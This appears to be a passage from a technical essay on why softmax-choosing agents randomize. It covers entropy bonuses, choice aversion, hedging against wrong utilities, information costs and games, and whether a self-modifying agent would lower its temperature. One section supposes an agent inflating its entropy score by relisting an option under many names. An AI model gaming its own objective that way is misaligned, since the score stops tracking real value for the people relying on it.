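The example with A, B and C satisfies it. The full menu is worth 3.349 at T = 1. Removing A would lower its value by 1.222, removing B by 0.300 and removing C by 0.036. The agent's probability of choosing an option is always 1 − exp(−loss/T), where the loss is the drop in value from removing that option. This gives the earlier probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035.

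Pitis proves that these axioms leave no other possibility. The menu can be built up one option at a time, starting with A, which alone is worth 3. The agent would choose B over A with probability 0.269, so adding B must raise the value by an amount that depends only on 0.269. Adding C must then raise it by an amount that depends only on 0.035. Adding C before B changes these probabilities but must lead to the same total. The totals match for every menu only if an option that the agent chooses with probability p adds −T ln(1 − p). In the first order the additions are 0.313 and 0.036, and in the second they are 0.049 and 0.300. Both bring the total to 3.349. In general, the value of a menu is T ln Σ exp(u(a)/T), which is expected utility plus T times entropy. With one more axiom, which makes the agent's plans consistent over time, the result extends to sequences of decisions.

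A maximizer breaks these axioms because it gives both B and C zero probability even though B is better. An agent whose softmax choices are error breaks them too. If all its options are equally good, removing one doesn't lower the menu's value, whether there are three options or thirty. But the agent chooses that option with probability 1/3 from three and 1/30 from thirty, so the probability can't depend only on how much value the menu loses when the option is removed.

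Pitis interprets the entropy term as an "option premium", the value of being able to choose an outcome instead of having it imposed. An agent that makes its own random choices can change them if it learns something new, but an agent bound by an external lottery can't. That seems a good reason to prefer choosing an outcome to being assigned one, but a weaker reason to value entropy. A maximizer facing A, B and C could also switch to B if it learned something new, yet it gets no premium because its entropy is 0. There is also nothing new to learn if the utilities are fixed at 3, 2 and 0.

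Pitis acknowledges this gap. The theorem assumes that choice is valuable, and the axioms don't explain why. Whether to build an agent that values its own ability to choose, or one that simply takes the best option, is a design decision. The axioms also don't determine the size of T. They show that a taste for variety is coherent, which answers the claim that a rational agent must get rid of it, but an agent without that taste won't acquire it from the axioms. A softmax agent that values its menus by expected utility alone already rejects Value IIA, and it will lower its temperature.

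### Copies of the same option

Awkwardly, the entropy bonus rewards an agent for having more options even if they are all the same. A single option worth 3 gives the agent a value of 3, but two identical copies of it give 3 + T ln 2, or 3.693 at T = 1. A panel of a thousand identical buttons that do nothing is worth T ln 1000, or 6.908 at T = 1, so at that temperature the agent would prefer the panel to the choice among A, B and C.

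An agent that can rewrite itself could exploit this without changing anything in the world. It could list A in its program under a thousand different names, and the value of its menu would rise to nearly 10. An agent that regards its randomness as error would instead delete copies. A second copy of B lowers that agent's expected utility but raises the perturbed-utility agent's score from 3.349 to 3.580.

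An agent can value variety without counting each label as a separate option. If valuing randomness required that, it would be hard to take seriously as a value. In the random-utility model, two copies of an option should share the same shock, since a diner in the mood for fish is equally in the mood for the same fish under another name. The second copy then never changes the highest total, so it adds nothing. Fudenberg and Strzalecki point out that a larger menu always gives another chance of a good shock unless some of the shocks are perfectly correlated, as they are here.

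For perturbed utility, Pitis recommends nested logit, which groups similar options. The agent chooses a group and then an option within it, with a separate temperature for each step. If the two temperatures are equal, this is ordinary softmax. For the language model with ten paraphrases and one different reply, setting the within-group temperature to half the between-group temperature cuts the paraphrases' combined share of the probability from 91% to 76%. As the within-group temperature approaches zero, their share falls to 50%, so having ten copies no longer makes that reply more likely.

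An agent like this could lower the temperature within each group to zero, since it gains nothing by varying its choice among copies, and keep the temperature between groups. It would still choose randomly between A and B, as long as they differ in some way it cares about.

### Agents that dislike long menus

Some agents may find long menus a burden. Fudenberg and Strzalecki extend the softmax model to allow for this by adding a parameter κ for "choice aversion". With the spread of the shocks set to 1, a menu of n options is worth

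ln Σ exp(u(a)) − κ ln n

An agent with κ = 0 likes every extra option. An agent with κ = 1 is indifferent to adding a second option exactly as good as its only one, and it wants to remove any option it would choose less often than if it picked uniformly at random.

κ has no effect on the choice probabilities within a given menu. It matters only when the agent chooses between menus or decides when to choose from one. In an example from Fudenberg and Strzalecki, a student can either start work now and have to take one particular job later, or go to college and later choose between two jobs. Suppose that all three jobs are equally good, that college is as pleasant as working, and that she hardly discounts the future. With κ = 0 she goes to college about two thirds of the time, because it leads to a choice. With κ = 1 she goes half the time. Timing also distinguishes the agents, since one with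 κ = 0 prefers to make decisions early, while one with κ of 1 or more prefers to put them off.

Tests like these could help predict whether a softmax agent would cool, which its choices from a single menu can't do. But they aren't conclusive. Fudenberg and Strzalecki note that κ = 1 fits an agent that spends effort to avoid errors, but also one that has real passing tastes and finds reading through a menu tiresome. They know of no data on how common the different attitudes are. They say they would sometimes prefer a menu with one great option to the same menu with several awful options added, because people make mistakes.

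Disliking long menus gives a perturbed-utility agent no new reason to behave less randomly with the menu it has. The penalty is the same however it chooses from that menu, so moving to other probabilities still costs it T times the KL divergence. But it could change how the agent feels about T itself. To let T vary, measure utilities in units of T and then convert back, which multiplies both terms by T:

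T ln Σ exp(u(a)/T) − κT ln n

This score changes with T at the rate H − κ ln n. With A, B and C at T = 1, the rate is 0.714 − 1.099κ, which is zero when κ is about 0.65. A slightly higher temperature raises the score if κ is below that value and lowers it if κ is above. The threshold depends on the agent's starting temperature. It is 0.35 at T = 0.5 and 0.87 at T = 2, because a warmer agent has more entropy and so a larger κ is needed to offset it.

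As before, this matters only to an agent whose present utility function scores the spread of its tastes, such as the diner who wants to enjoy their meals. If that diner has κ = 0.5, the menu is worth 2.800 at T = 1. Cooling to T = 0.9 would lower this slightly, to 2.786, but cooling completely, which removes passing tastes, would raise it to 3. So the diner might try a little cooling, find that it made things worse, and never discover that complete cooling would help. With κ = 1, the menu is worth only 2.250 at T = 1, and every step of cooling helps.

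An agent that dislikes long menus can also shorten them. At T = 1, it gains by removing C if κ is above about 0.09, and by removing B as well if κ is above 0.45. This holds for both a perturbed-utility agent and the diner, because T doesn't change. With only A left on the menu, the agent always chooses A, as a maximizer would, even though its temperature is still 1.

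## If the randomness is a hedge, the agent would keep it while its doubt lasts

An agent may also choose randomly because it doubts its own utilities. It assigns A, B and C utilities of 3, 2 and 0, but suspects that some of these are wrong. If it has overrated A and always takes it, it loses utility at every choice. Spreading its choices reduces that loss.

Doubt about its utility function doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to randomize. Suppose the agent has two candidate utility functions for a pair of options, X and Y. X is worth 4 and Y is worth 0 under the first, while X is worth 0 and Y is worth 2 under the second. If the agent thinks the two functions are equally likely, it can average them, which makes X worth 2 and Y worth 1, so it should always take X. The average is just another utility function, and no random mixture beats the best option under a single utility function.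 The agent has a reason to randomize only if it handles its doubt in some other way, perhaps because it can't assign probabilities to the candidates.

### Judging by the worst case

In *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, Appel proposes that the agent judge each policy by the lowest score any candidate gives it. Always taking X then scores 0 because the second candidate gives it 0, and always taking Y scores 0 because the first does. Taking X a third of the time scores 4/3 under both candidates, which is the most the agent can guarantee. Appel calls a set of candidates used this way an infrafunction.

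The score peaks in the middle because it is concave. Under any one candidate, a mixture is worth the weighted average of its options, so its value follows a straight line as the probability of X goes from 0 to 1. One line rises from 0 to 4 and the other falls from 2 to 0. The score is the lower of the two at each point, so it rises until they cross and then falls. Appel proves that, under mild technical conditions, the worst case over any set of utility functions is a concave score on probability distributions, and every concave score is the worst case over some set of utility functions. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves a similar result for sequences of decisions, where maximizing any concave score amounts to maximizing reward against an adversary who chooses the reward function and is penalized for the choice.

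An agent can be less pessimistic than one that judges by the worst case and still want to randomize. Appel concedes that judging by the worst case looks "a bit sketchy", but other ways of combining the candidates, such as the geometric mean, also give concave scores. For X and Y, the geometric mean is √(4p × 2(1 − p)), where p is the probability of X, and it is highest when p = 1/2.

### The doubt that produces softmax

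Appel didn't know what kind of uncertainty about a utility function would make an agent choose by softmax, and admitted to not having tried very hard to find out. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) gives an answer, which extends a result for single choices from *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014).

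The agent first fixes its choice probabilities, p. An imaginary adversary then changes the utilities. Let d(a) be the amount by which the adversary lowers the utility of option a, with a negative d(a) meaning a rise. Let q be a reference distribution, which in the example is the even lottery over A, B and C. The adversary may make any set of changes that satisfies

Σ q(a) exp(d(a)/T) ≤ 1

At T = 1, the three exponentials therefore can't add up to more than 3. They already add up to 3 if the adversary changes nothing, so it can lower one option only by raising another. To lower A by 0.5 while leaving B alone, it must raise C by about 1.05. It can't lower A by more than ln 3, or about 1.099, however much it raises the others.

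To find the worst the adversary can do, define r(a) = q(a) exp(d(a)/T). The rule says that the r(a) add up to at most 1, and the adversary gains nothing by leaving any of this allowance unused, so treat r as a probability distribution. Then d(a) = T ln(r(a)/q(a)), and the agent's average loss is

Σ p(a)d(a) = T Σ p(a) ln(r(a)/q(a)) = T × KL(p‖q) − T × KL(p‖r)

The adversary controls only the last term. A KL divergence is never negative, so it does best by making r equal to p. The agent's guaranteed utility is therefore

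Σ p(a)u(a) − T × KL(p‖q)

With an even reference, this equals expected utility plus T times entropy, less the constant T ln 3, so softmax maximizes it.

In the example at T = 1, the softmax agent guarantees itself 2.635 − 0.385 = 2.250. The maximizer guarantees itself 3 − 1.099 = 1.901, and an agent that picks evenly gets 1.667. Compared with the maximizer, the softmax agent gives up 0.365 if its utilities are right, but raises its guarantee by 0.349.

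Against the softmax agent, the adversary's best changes are d(a) = T ln(p(a)/q(a)). The adversary lowers A by 0.750, raises B by 0.250 and raises C by 2.250, which makes all three worth 2.250 and leaves the agent indifferent among them. Ortega and Lee point out that this indifference is a familiar property of equilibrium in games, where each player's mixed strategy leaves the other with nothing to gain by switching.

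Brekelmans and colleagues also work out the adversary's changes for an agent that moves around a grid, with a reward of 5 for reaching a goal and a penalty of 1 for stepping in water. Next to the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for stepping towards it and raises the reward for stepping towards the water. The agent can withstand large changes at a high temperature but scores lower, while at a low temperature it behaves almost like a maximizer and can withstand only small changes.

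### Ambiguity about one's own tastes

Fudenberg and colleagues reached much the same result from economics. In their model, an agent that takes an option gets the option's known utility plus an unknown bonus. A hostile Nature sets the bonuses and incurs a larger penalty for smaller ones, so it leaves the large bonuses on options the agent rarely takes. They prove that every perturbed-utility agent of the kind they study chooses as if it were guarding against such a Nature, and that the converse holds. For softmax, the penalty for a bonus of ε is T exp(−ε/T), and Nature's best bonus for an option chosen with probability p is −T ln p.

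At T = 1 the bonuses are 0.349 for A, 1.349 for B and 3.349 for C. These equal the average winning shocks of the agent with passing tastes, although here they are only something the agent fears. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that the agent may want to avoid regret, since it worries that whatever it neglects will turn out to have been very good.

All of Nature's bonuses are positive, which is odd if the agent is a pessimist. The same thing happens in the adversary's rule without the reference distribution, where the exponentials must add up to at most 1 instead of 3. The adversary then has to raise the utility of every option, so it can't leave the agent's utilities at 3, 2 and 0. Brekelmans and colleagues show that this version had led earlier researchers to the strange conclusion that a higher temperature might make an agent less robust. Including the reference distribution lowers every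 bonus by T ln 3, which gives the changes of −0.750, 0.250 and 2.250.

The difference affects how the agent compares menus, but not what it chooses from a given menu. A panel of a thousand buttons that do nothing is worth 6.908 to an agent that values variety for its own sake, but 0 to a hedging agent, because having many worthless options doesn't protect it from anything.

### Deleting the doubt

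A self-modifying agent could lower only its temperature, or it could also delete some of its doubt. The table shows what each change would guarantee to an agent with T = 1.

| New temperature | Guarantee under the present doubt | Guarantee under the new doubt |
|---|---|---|
| approaching 0 | 1.901 | 3.000 |
| 0.5 | 2.156 | 2.515 |
| 1 | 2.250 | 2.250 |
| 2 | 2.157 | 2.011 |
| 10 | 1.810 | 1.743 |

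An agent that judged each change by the standard it would have afterwards would lower its temperature to zero, because an agent with no doubts expects to get the full 3. With a taste for variety, the same way of judging leads the agent to raise its temperature forever instead. An agent that judges by its present standard keeps its temperature at 1, because its utilities would be just as likely to be wrong if it stopped doubting them.

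It would also refuse to delete B and C from its menu. With only A left, an even reference would put all its weight on A, so the adversary could no longer lower A's value and the guarantee would appear to be 3, even though A would be just as doubtful as before.

### When evidence narrows the doubt

Evidence is a legitimate way to reduce doubt. Suppose the agent learns that all its possible errors are half as large as it feared. Halving every d(a) in the adversary's rule has the same effect as halving T, so the agent's temperature should fall from 1 to exactly 0.5, and its guarantee rises to 2.515. If it becomes certain of its utilities, its temperature should fall to zero. The agent would keep its rule for turning doubt into randomness, but the temperature that rule sets will fall as evidence reduces its doubt, without any self-modification.

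Evidence may not narrow the doubt so evenly. If the agent learns that A is worth exactly 3 and nothing else, it should always take A, even though it is still unsure about B and C. If it learns only that B is worth exactly 2, it should take A 95% of the time, C 5% of the time, and never B, because mixing A and C guarantees it 2.355, more than the 2 it would get from B. Softmax with the original utilities can't produce these probabilities at any temperature, so this agent has a reason to change its rule as well as its temperature.

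Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, study a different kind of doubt, in which an agent doesn't know its goal and keeps trying until it succeeds. In one of their examples, a cookie is hidden in one of two jars. Suppose it is in the left-hand jar with probability 0.8. An agent that always opens that jar has a 0.2 probability of never finding the cookie. They show that an agent using one fixed policy for every attempt needs the fewest tries, on average, if it chooses each jar in proportion to the square root of the probability that the jar holds the cookie. Here the agent would open the left-hand jar two thirds of the time and need 1.8 tries on average. This is a softmax choice at T = 2 if the utility of a jar is the logarithm of that probability.

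An agent that remembers its last attempt does better. It opens the left-hand jar first, and if that one is empty, it has no doubt left and opens the other. This takes 1.2 tries on average and requires no randomness. In Eysenbach and Levine's example of a doctor treating an unknown illness, each failed treatment is also evidence, so a doctor who keeps notes has little reason to prescribe at random.

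Some doubt may be permanent. Appel describes an agent that thinks its utility function is "unfixably corrupted", so no observation could show it how the true function differs. If a softmax agent has this kind of doubt, its temperature never falls.

### After the draw

The agent makes its guarantee before it knows which option it will draw. About 3.5% of the time it draws C and then has to decide whether to go through with it.

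Suppose the agent draws C, then judges the situation afresh with the same doubts. Taking C guarantees only −1.099, since the adversary can lower its value by up to 1.099. Taking A guarantees 1.901, and drawing again guarantees 2.250, so the agent draws again. It would also draw again if it had drawn A, so it would never act. If it is allowed only one draw, it ignores the result and takes A, as a maximizer would. An agent that foresees this has a reason to rewrite itself so that it obeys its draws.

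Appel gives a rule for updating the agent's objective that has this effect. After drawing C, the agent scores its whole policy under each candidate utility function. Each score counts what it does now, weighted by the 3.5% chance of drawing C, together with what it would have done if it had drawn A or B. The agent then compares policies by their lowest score. If it goes through with C, its policy is still softmax and guarantees 2.250. If it switches to A, its policy becomes A 74% of the time and B 26% of the time, which guarantees 2.214, so it takes C.

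The general result is Appel's dynamic consistency theorem, which holds for any infrafunction, environment, and history. If an agent goes on to optimize the properly updated infrafunction, its overall policy will score at least as well, by the original infrafunction, as it would if the agent switched to any other objective. An ordinary utility function is one such objective, so the agent never gains by turning itself into a maximizer. The proof, in *Infrafunctions Proofs*, is short because the updated objective ranks the agent's remaining plans by how well the whole policy scores when everything outside the current history stays fixed. The best remaining plan by that ranking is therefore also the best for the policy as a whole.

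The drawback is that the agent, unlike an ordinary maximizer, has to take account of histories that didn't occur. It needs to know what it would have done in each one, because the worse a candidate utility function does in those histories, the more attention it may need now. Ten choices among three options give 59,049 possible histories. Two agents with the same doubts and evidence may also act differently because they had different plans for situations that never arose.

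Husain and colleagues prove that the hedging agent's policy is also optimal for the fixed utility function that the adversary ends up choosing. In the example, that function makes every option worth 2.250. An agent that kept judging by it would lose nothing by taking either C or A, so the function gives it no reason to obey the draw.

### If the adversary sees the draw

The hedge fails if the adversary can wait until the agent has drawn an option. It can then raise the other two enormously, which lowers the drawn option by nearly 1.099. A is worth 1.901 when drawn, B 0.901 and C −1.099. The softmax agent averages 1.536, less than the maximizer's 1.901. Ortega and Lee's formulas show that when the opponent answers the agent's actual move, the agent's score is again a weighted average over its options. Some single option is therefore always best, and this agent would lower its temperature to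 zero.

Mistakes in an agent's utility function usually exist before it randomly picks an action, and they don't depend on which action it picks. Randomizing is therefore a sound hedge against the agent's own errors of judgement, but it's less reliable against a rival who watches what the agent does and then responds.

If the same errors persist over many choices, the agent may not need random draws. A fixed timetable that takes A, B and C in the softmax proportions gives the same average guarantee, because an error in A affects the same share of choices. Investors hedge this way when they divide money among several assets, and Ortega and Lee show that standard portfolio theory also amounts to a game against an adversary, with a different penalty. One commenter on Appel's post disliked having to treat randomness as essential, and in cases like these it isn't. But if the adversary knows the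 timetable and can change the utilities before each choice, the agent's average guarantee falls to 1.536, so an agent facing that threat would keep its random draws.

### How wrong the utilities can be

Another commenter on Appel's post objected that it had "hidden most of the difficulty of reflective stability in the bound". The bound is Appel's assumption, made for a related random rule, that the error in the utility function is small on average under a reference distribution. The commenter argued that if someone could establish this bound, a simpler agent using the rule would already be stable, because the bound could hold only if any plan that led to a disaster were very rare under the reference distribution.

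This applies to softmax too. The hedging agent's temperature reflects an assumption about how wrong its utilities can be, and the mathematics doesn't determine what that temperature should be. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021), a later paper by Eysenbach and Levine, reports that simple agents with an entropy bonus do about as well as, and sometimes better than, purpose-built robust methods on the tests designed for those methods. But it also says that someone has to choose the size of the bonus, and that the set of errors the agent can withstand isn't always simple.

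The set is also odd because it leaves out the possibility that the agent has overrated A and is right about everything else. The adversary can lower one option's value only by raising another's. If A is really worth 2, the maximizer gets 2 and the softmax agent gets only 1.930. The gap is larger if only C is misjudged and is really worth −100. The maximizer still gets 3 because it never takes C, while the softmax agent takes C 3.5% of the time and averages −0.877.

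So softmax is a good hedge for an agent that may have misordered its options, but not for one that may have missed a catastrophe. If the agent came to think C might be a disaster, it would have a reason to stop choosing C. Appel's theorem doesn't contradict this, because it takes the agent's set of candidate utility functions as given.

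## If the randomness saves effort, the agent would cool until precision costs too much

Finding the best option takes time, energy and attention. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) gives the example of an antelope choosing which way to run from a predator. If the antelope compared every escape route first, the predator would probably catch it before it finished.

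An agent in this position cares only about the utilities of 3, 2 and 0, as it would if its randomness were error. But choosing more accurately takes effort, and past a certain point the improvement isn't worth the effort. The agent would therefore refuse to choose more precisely while precision takes as much effort as it does now, but it would welcome anything that reduced that effort.

### The price of leaving the default

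Suppose the agent would choose from a default distribution q if it didn't think, and that moving away from q takes effort. Ortega and Braun derive a formula for this effort from three conditions: the effort of bringing about an outcome depends only on how probable the outcome was, less probable outcomes take more effort, and the effort for two successive steps is the sum of the effort for each. Only a logarithm satisfies all three, so making an outcome x certain takes effort −T ln q(x), where T is the effort per nat.

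If q gives A, B and C equal probability, making A certain takes T ln 3 of effort, or 1.099 at T = 1. The agent could also do this in two steps with the same total effort. At T = 1, ruling out C takes ln(3/2), or 0.405, and then ruling out B takes ln 2, or 0.693. Ortega and Braun compare this to a gas molecule in a box. The work a piston must do to confine the molecule to part of the box also depends on the logarithm of that part's share of the volume.

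An agent that only shifts its odds from q to p pays the average of T ln(p(a)/q(a)), which is T times the KL divergence. It therefore maximizes

Σ p(a)u(a) − T × KL(p‖q)

This quantity is a free energy, in the language of physics, with its sign reversed. To find the best p, imagine moving a little probability from option b to option a. The agent gains u(a) − u(b) per unit of probability moved, and its cost rises by T ln(p(a)/q(a)) − T ln(p(b)/q(b)). At the best p no such move helps, so

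u(a) − T ln(p(a)/q(a)) = F

must have the same value F for every option. Solving for p(a) gives

p(a) = q(a) exp((u(a) − F)/T)

and because the probabilities add up to 1,

F = T ln Σ q(a) exp(u(a)/T)

When the default q is uniform, this is the softmax formula. F is also the total score the agent maximizes, because it equals the average of u(a) − T ln(p(a)/q(a)) over the agent's choices. At T = 1, the agent's expected utility is 2.635, and subtracting the 0.385 penalty for precision leaves a score of 2.250.

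An uneven default changes the agent's choices. An agent that would choose B 60% of the time without thinking, and A and C 20% each, chooses B 51% of the time and A only 46% at T = 1. Raising the temperature moves this agent toward its default probabilities rather than toward equal ones.

### What the agent pays for

It may seem odd that an agent should need any effort to choose between options whose utilities it has already written down as 3, 2 and 0. If it always faced the same three options, it could rewrite its default to "take A". It would then get 3 every time without departing from its default, and its temperature could stay at 1 without making a difference.

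So the account makes sense only if the agent faces problems that change, or that are too large to settle in advance. Ortega and Braun describe one such case, in which the agent draws options at random, keeps the best one so far, and stops when another draw isn't worth the effort. They prove that precision then corresponds to the number of draws. With three draws from the even lottery over A, B and C, the best option drawn is A with probability 0.704, B with 0.259 and C with 0.037. These are almost exactly the softmax probabilities at T = 1. The third draw adds 0.296 to the agent's expected utility and a fourth would add 0.148, so the agent stops at three if each draw takes effort equivalent to 0.2 units of utility.

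With only three options, this agent should check each once instead of drawing three times at random. That takes the same effort and always finds A, while random draws often repeat an option. An agent able to rewrite itself would make this change and become a maximizer. The change helps much less with millions of options, because random draws then seldom repeat and a systematic search would also have to stop early.

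Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* gives a more general account, in which the agent sacrifices some reward to learn what its options are worth. Suppose three unmarked buttons are worth 3, 2 and 0, and their order changes at random before every choice. The agent may investigate the buttons in any way it likes, losing T units of reward for each nat by which it reduces its uncertainty, and then presses the one that looks best. Matějka and McKay prove that its best strategy leads to softmax choices whenever the options look alike beforehand. If some look better than others, the same formula holds with an uneven default, which is the agent's average behaviour across all the problems it might face.

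They justify the penalty by imagining that the agent learns by asking yes-or-no questions, each of which takes a fixed amount of effort. The average number of questions it needs is proportional to the reduction in entropy. At T = 1, the agent with the three buttons acquires 0.385 nats of information per choice, or a little over half a question. Finding the best button every time would take 1.099 nats, and learning the whole order would take 1.792. The agent acquires only information that affects its choice, since distinguishing between two findings that lead it to press the same button would waste effort.

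Once this agent has its information, it maximizes expected value. It believes that the button it presses is worth 3 with probability 0.705, 2 with probability 0.260 and 0 with probability 0.035, for an average of 2.635, while each of the others is worth 1.182 on average. There is no noise to remove from its program after the investigation, so it can lower its temperature only by learning more before it chooses.

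Such an agent doesn't always act randomly when information takes a lot of effort to get. Matějka and McKay use the example of a traveller who knows how long the train takes but not whether the buses are fast. In a simpler version with one bus, suppose the train is worth 0.6 and the bus is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. If each nat of information takes more than about 1.2 off the value of the trip, the traveller learns nothing and always takes the train. If information were easier to get, they would sometimes take the bus, and an observer might think they had become more random when they had become better informed.

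### Cheaper precision

The agent with T = 1 could choose more precisely with the same effort per nat, or it could reduce the effort per nat, for example by finding a faster algorithm.

If this agent keeps the effort per unit of precision at 1 but chooses as it would at T = 0.5, its total effort rises by more than its expected utility. Its score falls by 0.094, just as the other agents' scores fall when their randomness is useful. If it instead halves the effort per unit of precision, its score rises by 0.265, from 2.250 to 2.515. Of this gain, 0.192 comes from making the same choices with less effort, and the rest comes from choosing more precisely because precision now takes less effort.

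*The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) interprets a score of this kind as a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed utility the agent would accept instead of making the decision. The agent would therefore give up as much as 0.265 in utility per choice to halve the price. If a one-time improvement that halved it took 100 in utility, the agent would recover that after 378 choices.

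There is a simple rule for small changes in price. A small rise in T increases the agent's costs by the KL divergence for each unit of the rise. As with the entropy bonus, the agent's slight adjustment of its choices adds almost nothing, so

dF/dT = −KL(p‖q)

When T = 1, the score falls at a rate of 0.385 as T rises. An agent with an entropy bonus makes the same choices, but its score rises at a rate of 0.714, which is the entropy of those choices. The two scores differ by T ln 3. This difference is constant at any given T, so it doesn't affect what the agent chooses, but it grows with T fast enough to reverse the sign of the slope.

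The table shows the effect of lowering T from 1 to 0.5 under each account. The third column gives the agent's score after the change minus its score before, each measured by the standard that applies at the time.

| Why the agent is random | Choosing as if T were 0.5 | Halving T itself | What halving T means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | +0.239 | +0.239 | Fewer mistakes |
| Passing tastes | −0.094 | −0.284 | Tastes vary half as much |
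| Taste for variety | −0.094 | −0.284 | Variety matters half as much |
| Hedging | −0.094 | +0.265 | Possible errors are half as large |
| Saved effort | −0.094 | +0.265 | Precision costs half as much |

The numbers are the same whether the randomness is for hedging or for saving effort, because both agents maximize expected utility minus T times the KL divergence. But a hedging agent can't really gain the 0.265 by editing itself, since its utilities would be just as likely to be wrong afterwards. An agent that saves effort can, because a better program reduces the work. Its goals stay the same, so it doesn't have to choose between its present standard and a future one.

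The agent does have to lower the actual effort of thinking, not just the T in its program. If it set T to zero while thinking remained as hard as before, it would act as a maximizer, lose 1.099 per choice to effort, and be left with 1.901. *Strategic Mistakes* (Flynn and Sastry, 2023) makes a similar distinction between models of random choice. In models where randomness saves effort, avoiding mistakes takes real effort, whereas in the random-utility model the choices that look random are already the best ones.

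Each cut in the price is worth more than an equal cut before it, because the agent acquires more information as the price falls. The gain per unit cut from the price is 0.385 at T = 1, 0.719 at T = 0.5 and close to 1.099 near zero, so a small cut may not be worth making even when a large one is. Suppose each unit cut from the price costs 0.5 per choice. Cutting T from 1 to 0.9 would then cost more than it gained, but cutting it to zero would cost 0.5 and gain 0.750.

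In practice, halving the temperature means making the program twice as efficient, which probably gets no easier each time. If each halving takes 0.1 off the payoff per choice, the first three are still worthwhile because they add 0.265, 0.215 and 0.133. The fourth would add 0.069, so the agent stops at T = 0.125, where it fails to pick A about three times in ten thousand.

### Buying precision directly

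Some agents can't change the price of information but can pay to raise their precision, for example by running more checks. Suppose that every unit of precision costs c per choice. As with an agent that regards its randomness as error, expected utility rises with precision at a rate equal to the variance of the utilities. The agent therefore keeps buying until

Var(u) = c

At c = 0.2, the agent choosing among A, B and C stops at a precision of about 1.57, or T ≈ 0.64. It then picks A 82% of the time, and its expected utility is 2.807. Subtracting 0.314 for the effort this precision takes leaves 2.493, compared with 2.435 at a precision of 1.

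The agent cools further when precision takes less effort. It stops at a precision of 2.20 when c, the effort per unit of precision, is 0.1, and at about 4.6 when c is 0.01. Once the agent rarely makes mistakes, each tenfold cut in c adds only about 2.3 units of precision, because the variance shrinks exponentially as precision rises. If c is constant and above zero, the agent stops short of becoming a maximizer.

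The agent would cool to zero temperature if extra precision took no effort, or if the effort for each additional unit fell fast enough to stay below the variance. It would also do so if it could use a routine that always finds the best option for a fixed effort of at most 0.507 per choice. That is the difference between 3 and the 2.493 it can get when each unit of precision takes additional effort.

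A constant penalty per nat gives a different result from a constant penalty per unit of precision. With an even default, the KL divergence grows with precision β at a rate of β × Var(u), so a penalty of T per nat grows at a rate of Tβ × Var(u). The benefit of precision grows at a rate of Var(u), and the two rates are equal at β = 1/T, whatever the utilities are. The variance cancels because when few mistakes are left to correct, more precision adds less to both the KL divergence and the benefit.

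The agent may also want different temperatures in different situations. Flynn and Sastry consider agents that must plan in advance and spend effort on every plan, even those they never use. Suppose the effort of planning lowers utility by 0.5 per nat, and the agent will choose among A, B and C in one of two situations, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The expected benefit of a plan is proportional to the probability of needing it, so the agent's temperature is 0.5 divided by that probability. It picks A 85% of the time in the common situation, where T is 0.56, and 42% of the time in the rare one, where T is 5. Flynn and Sastry use the same reasoning to explain why firms' prices vary more during high inflation, which is rare enough that few firms have planned for it carefully.

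### Precision in games

The value of precision can also depend on what other agents do. Economists often model imperfect players with quantal response equilibrium, in which each player makes a softmax choice based on how the others actually play. The usual version fixes each player's precision. *Endogenous quantal response equilibrium* (Friedman, 2020) lets players choose their precision in a two-stage game. Each player first picks the precision that is best for them after subtracting its cost, taking the others' later behaviour as given. The players then play the softmax equilibrium that results from those precisions. The fixed-precision model is a limiting case, for a suitable sequence of cost functions.

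The kicker and the goalkeeper show why players may stop cooling early. If the goalkeeper dives each way half the time, the kicker scores half the time by shooting right and a quarter of the time by shooting left. When the kicker also chooses evenly, the variance in payoff between the two sides is only 0.016 for each player. If a unit of precision takes effort worth more than 0.016 goals, neither player adds any. At equilibrium the kicker's two sides are equally good, so the variance is zero and the kicker wouldn't spend any effort to stay there.

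Gressani (2015), in *Endogeneous quantal response equilibrium for normal form games*, had already modelled players who use effort to raise their precision until the marginal benefit equals the marginal cost. In a simulated game of a hundred rounds, their precision rose quickly and then fluctuated between about 1.5 and 2.5, but play did not settle at the Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is an exact best reply to the other's. This is weak evidence about what precision is worth, because Gressani assumes a reward that grows with precision instead of calculating it from the game's payoffs.

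Precision can have a limit even when it takes no effort. In *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, Compte (2025) assumes that players learn what their options are worth from experience, and that experience is useful only if the other players keep behaving the same way. He starts with players who choose every option with equal probability, then gradually raises their precision. At each level, every player repeatedly makes a softmax reply to the others' latest behaviour. In some games, play always settles down, so precision can keep rising towards perfect play. In others, play becomes unstable above a certain precision, which Compte calls the barrier to learning.

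In matching pennies, a simple case, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If the player who wants a mismatch starts to favour heads very slightly, the other player's softmax reply at precision β favours heads by about β times as much, and the first player then favours tails by about β times that. The barrier is therefore at a precision of 1. Below it the imbalance dies out, and above it the imbalance grows until both players cycle between favouring heads and favouring tails.

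Compte applies the method to several games in which people are known to depart from perfect play, such as the traveller's dilemma, where each of two players names a sum and the one who names less earns a bonus. He finds that the predicted behaviour mostly fits the experimental data. But the barrier depends on how quickly players are assumed to react, and Compte acknowledges that more gradual adjustment would raise it. The barrier also applies to the players as a group, so a single agent might still gain by cooling while the others stayed the same. Compte leaves such private incentives for later work.

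Compte's results raise a difficulty for the idea that precision has a fixed cost per unit. Matějka and McKay point out that multiplying all the payoffs by ten has the same effect as dividing the cost of information by ten, so players should make far fewer mistakes when the stakes are higher. But Compte cites experiments by McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber in which behaviour hardly responded to such a change. His own prediction doesn't depend on the scale of the payoffs, because it comes from the point at which play becomes unstable.

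### The cost of deciding how much to think

Calculating the best precision also takes effort, which the analysis so far leaves out. So does deciding how much effort to put into that calculation, and so on without end. The statistician Leonard Savage saw a version of this problem in expected utility theory. To comply with the theory, someone betting on a distant digit of π would have to calculate it, even if the calculation cost more than the prize.

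Ortega and Braun avoid the regress by requiring that the agent cannot reason about its own limits. It searches at random until its resources run out, and only an outside observer sees that its choices follow softmax. This works for an ordinary agent but not for a self-modifying one, because choosing its own temperature means reasoning about its limits.

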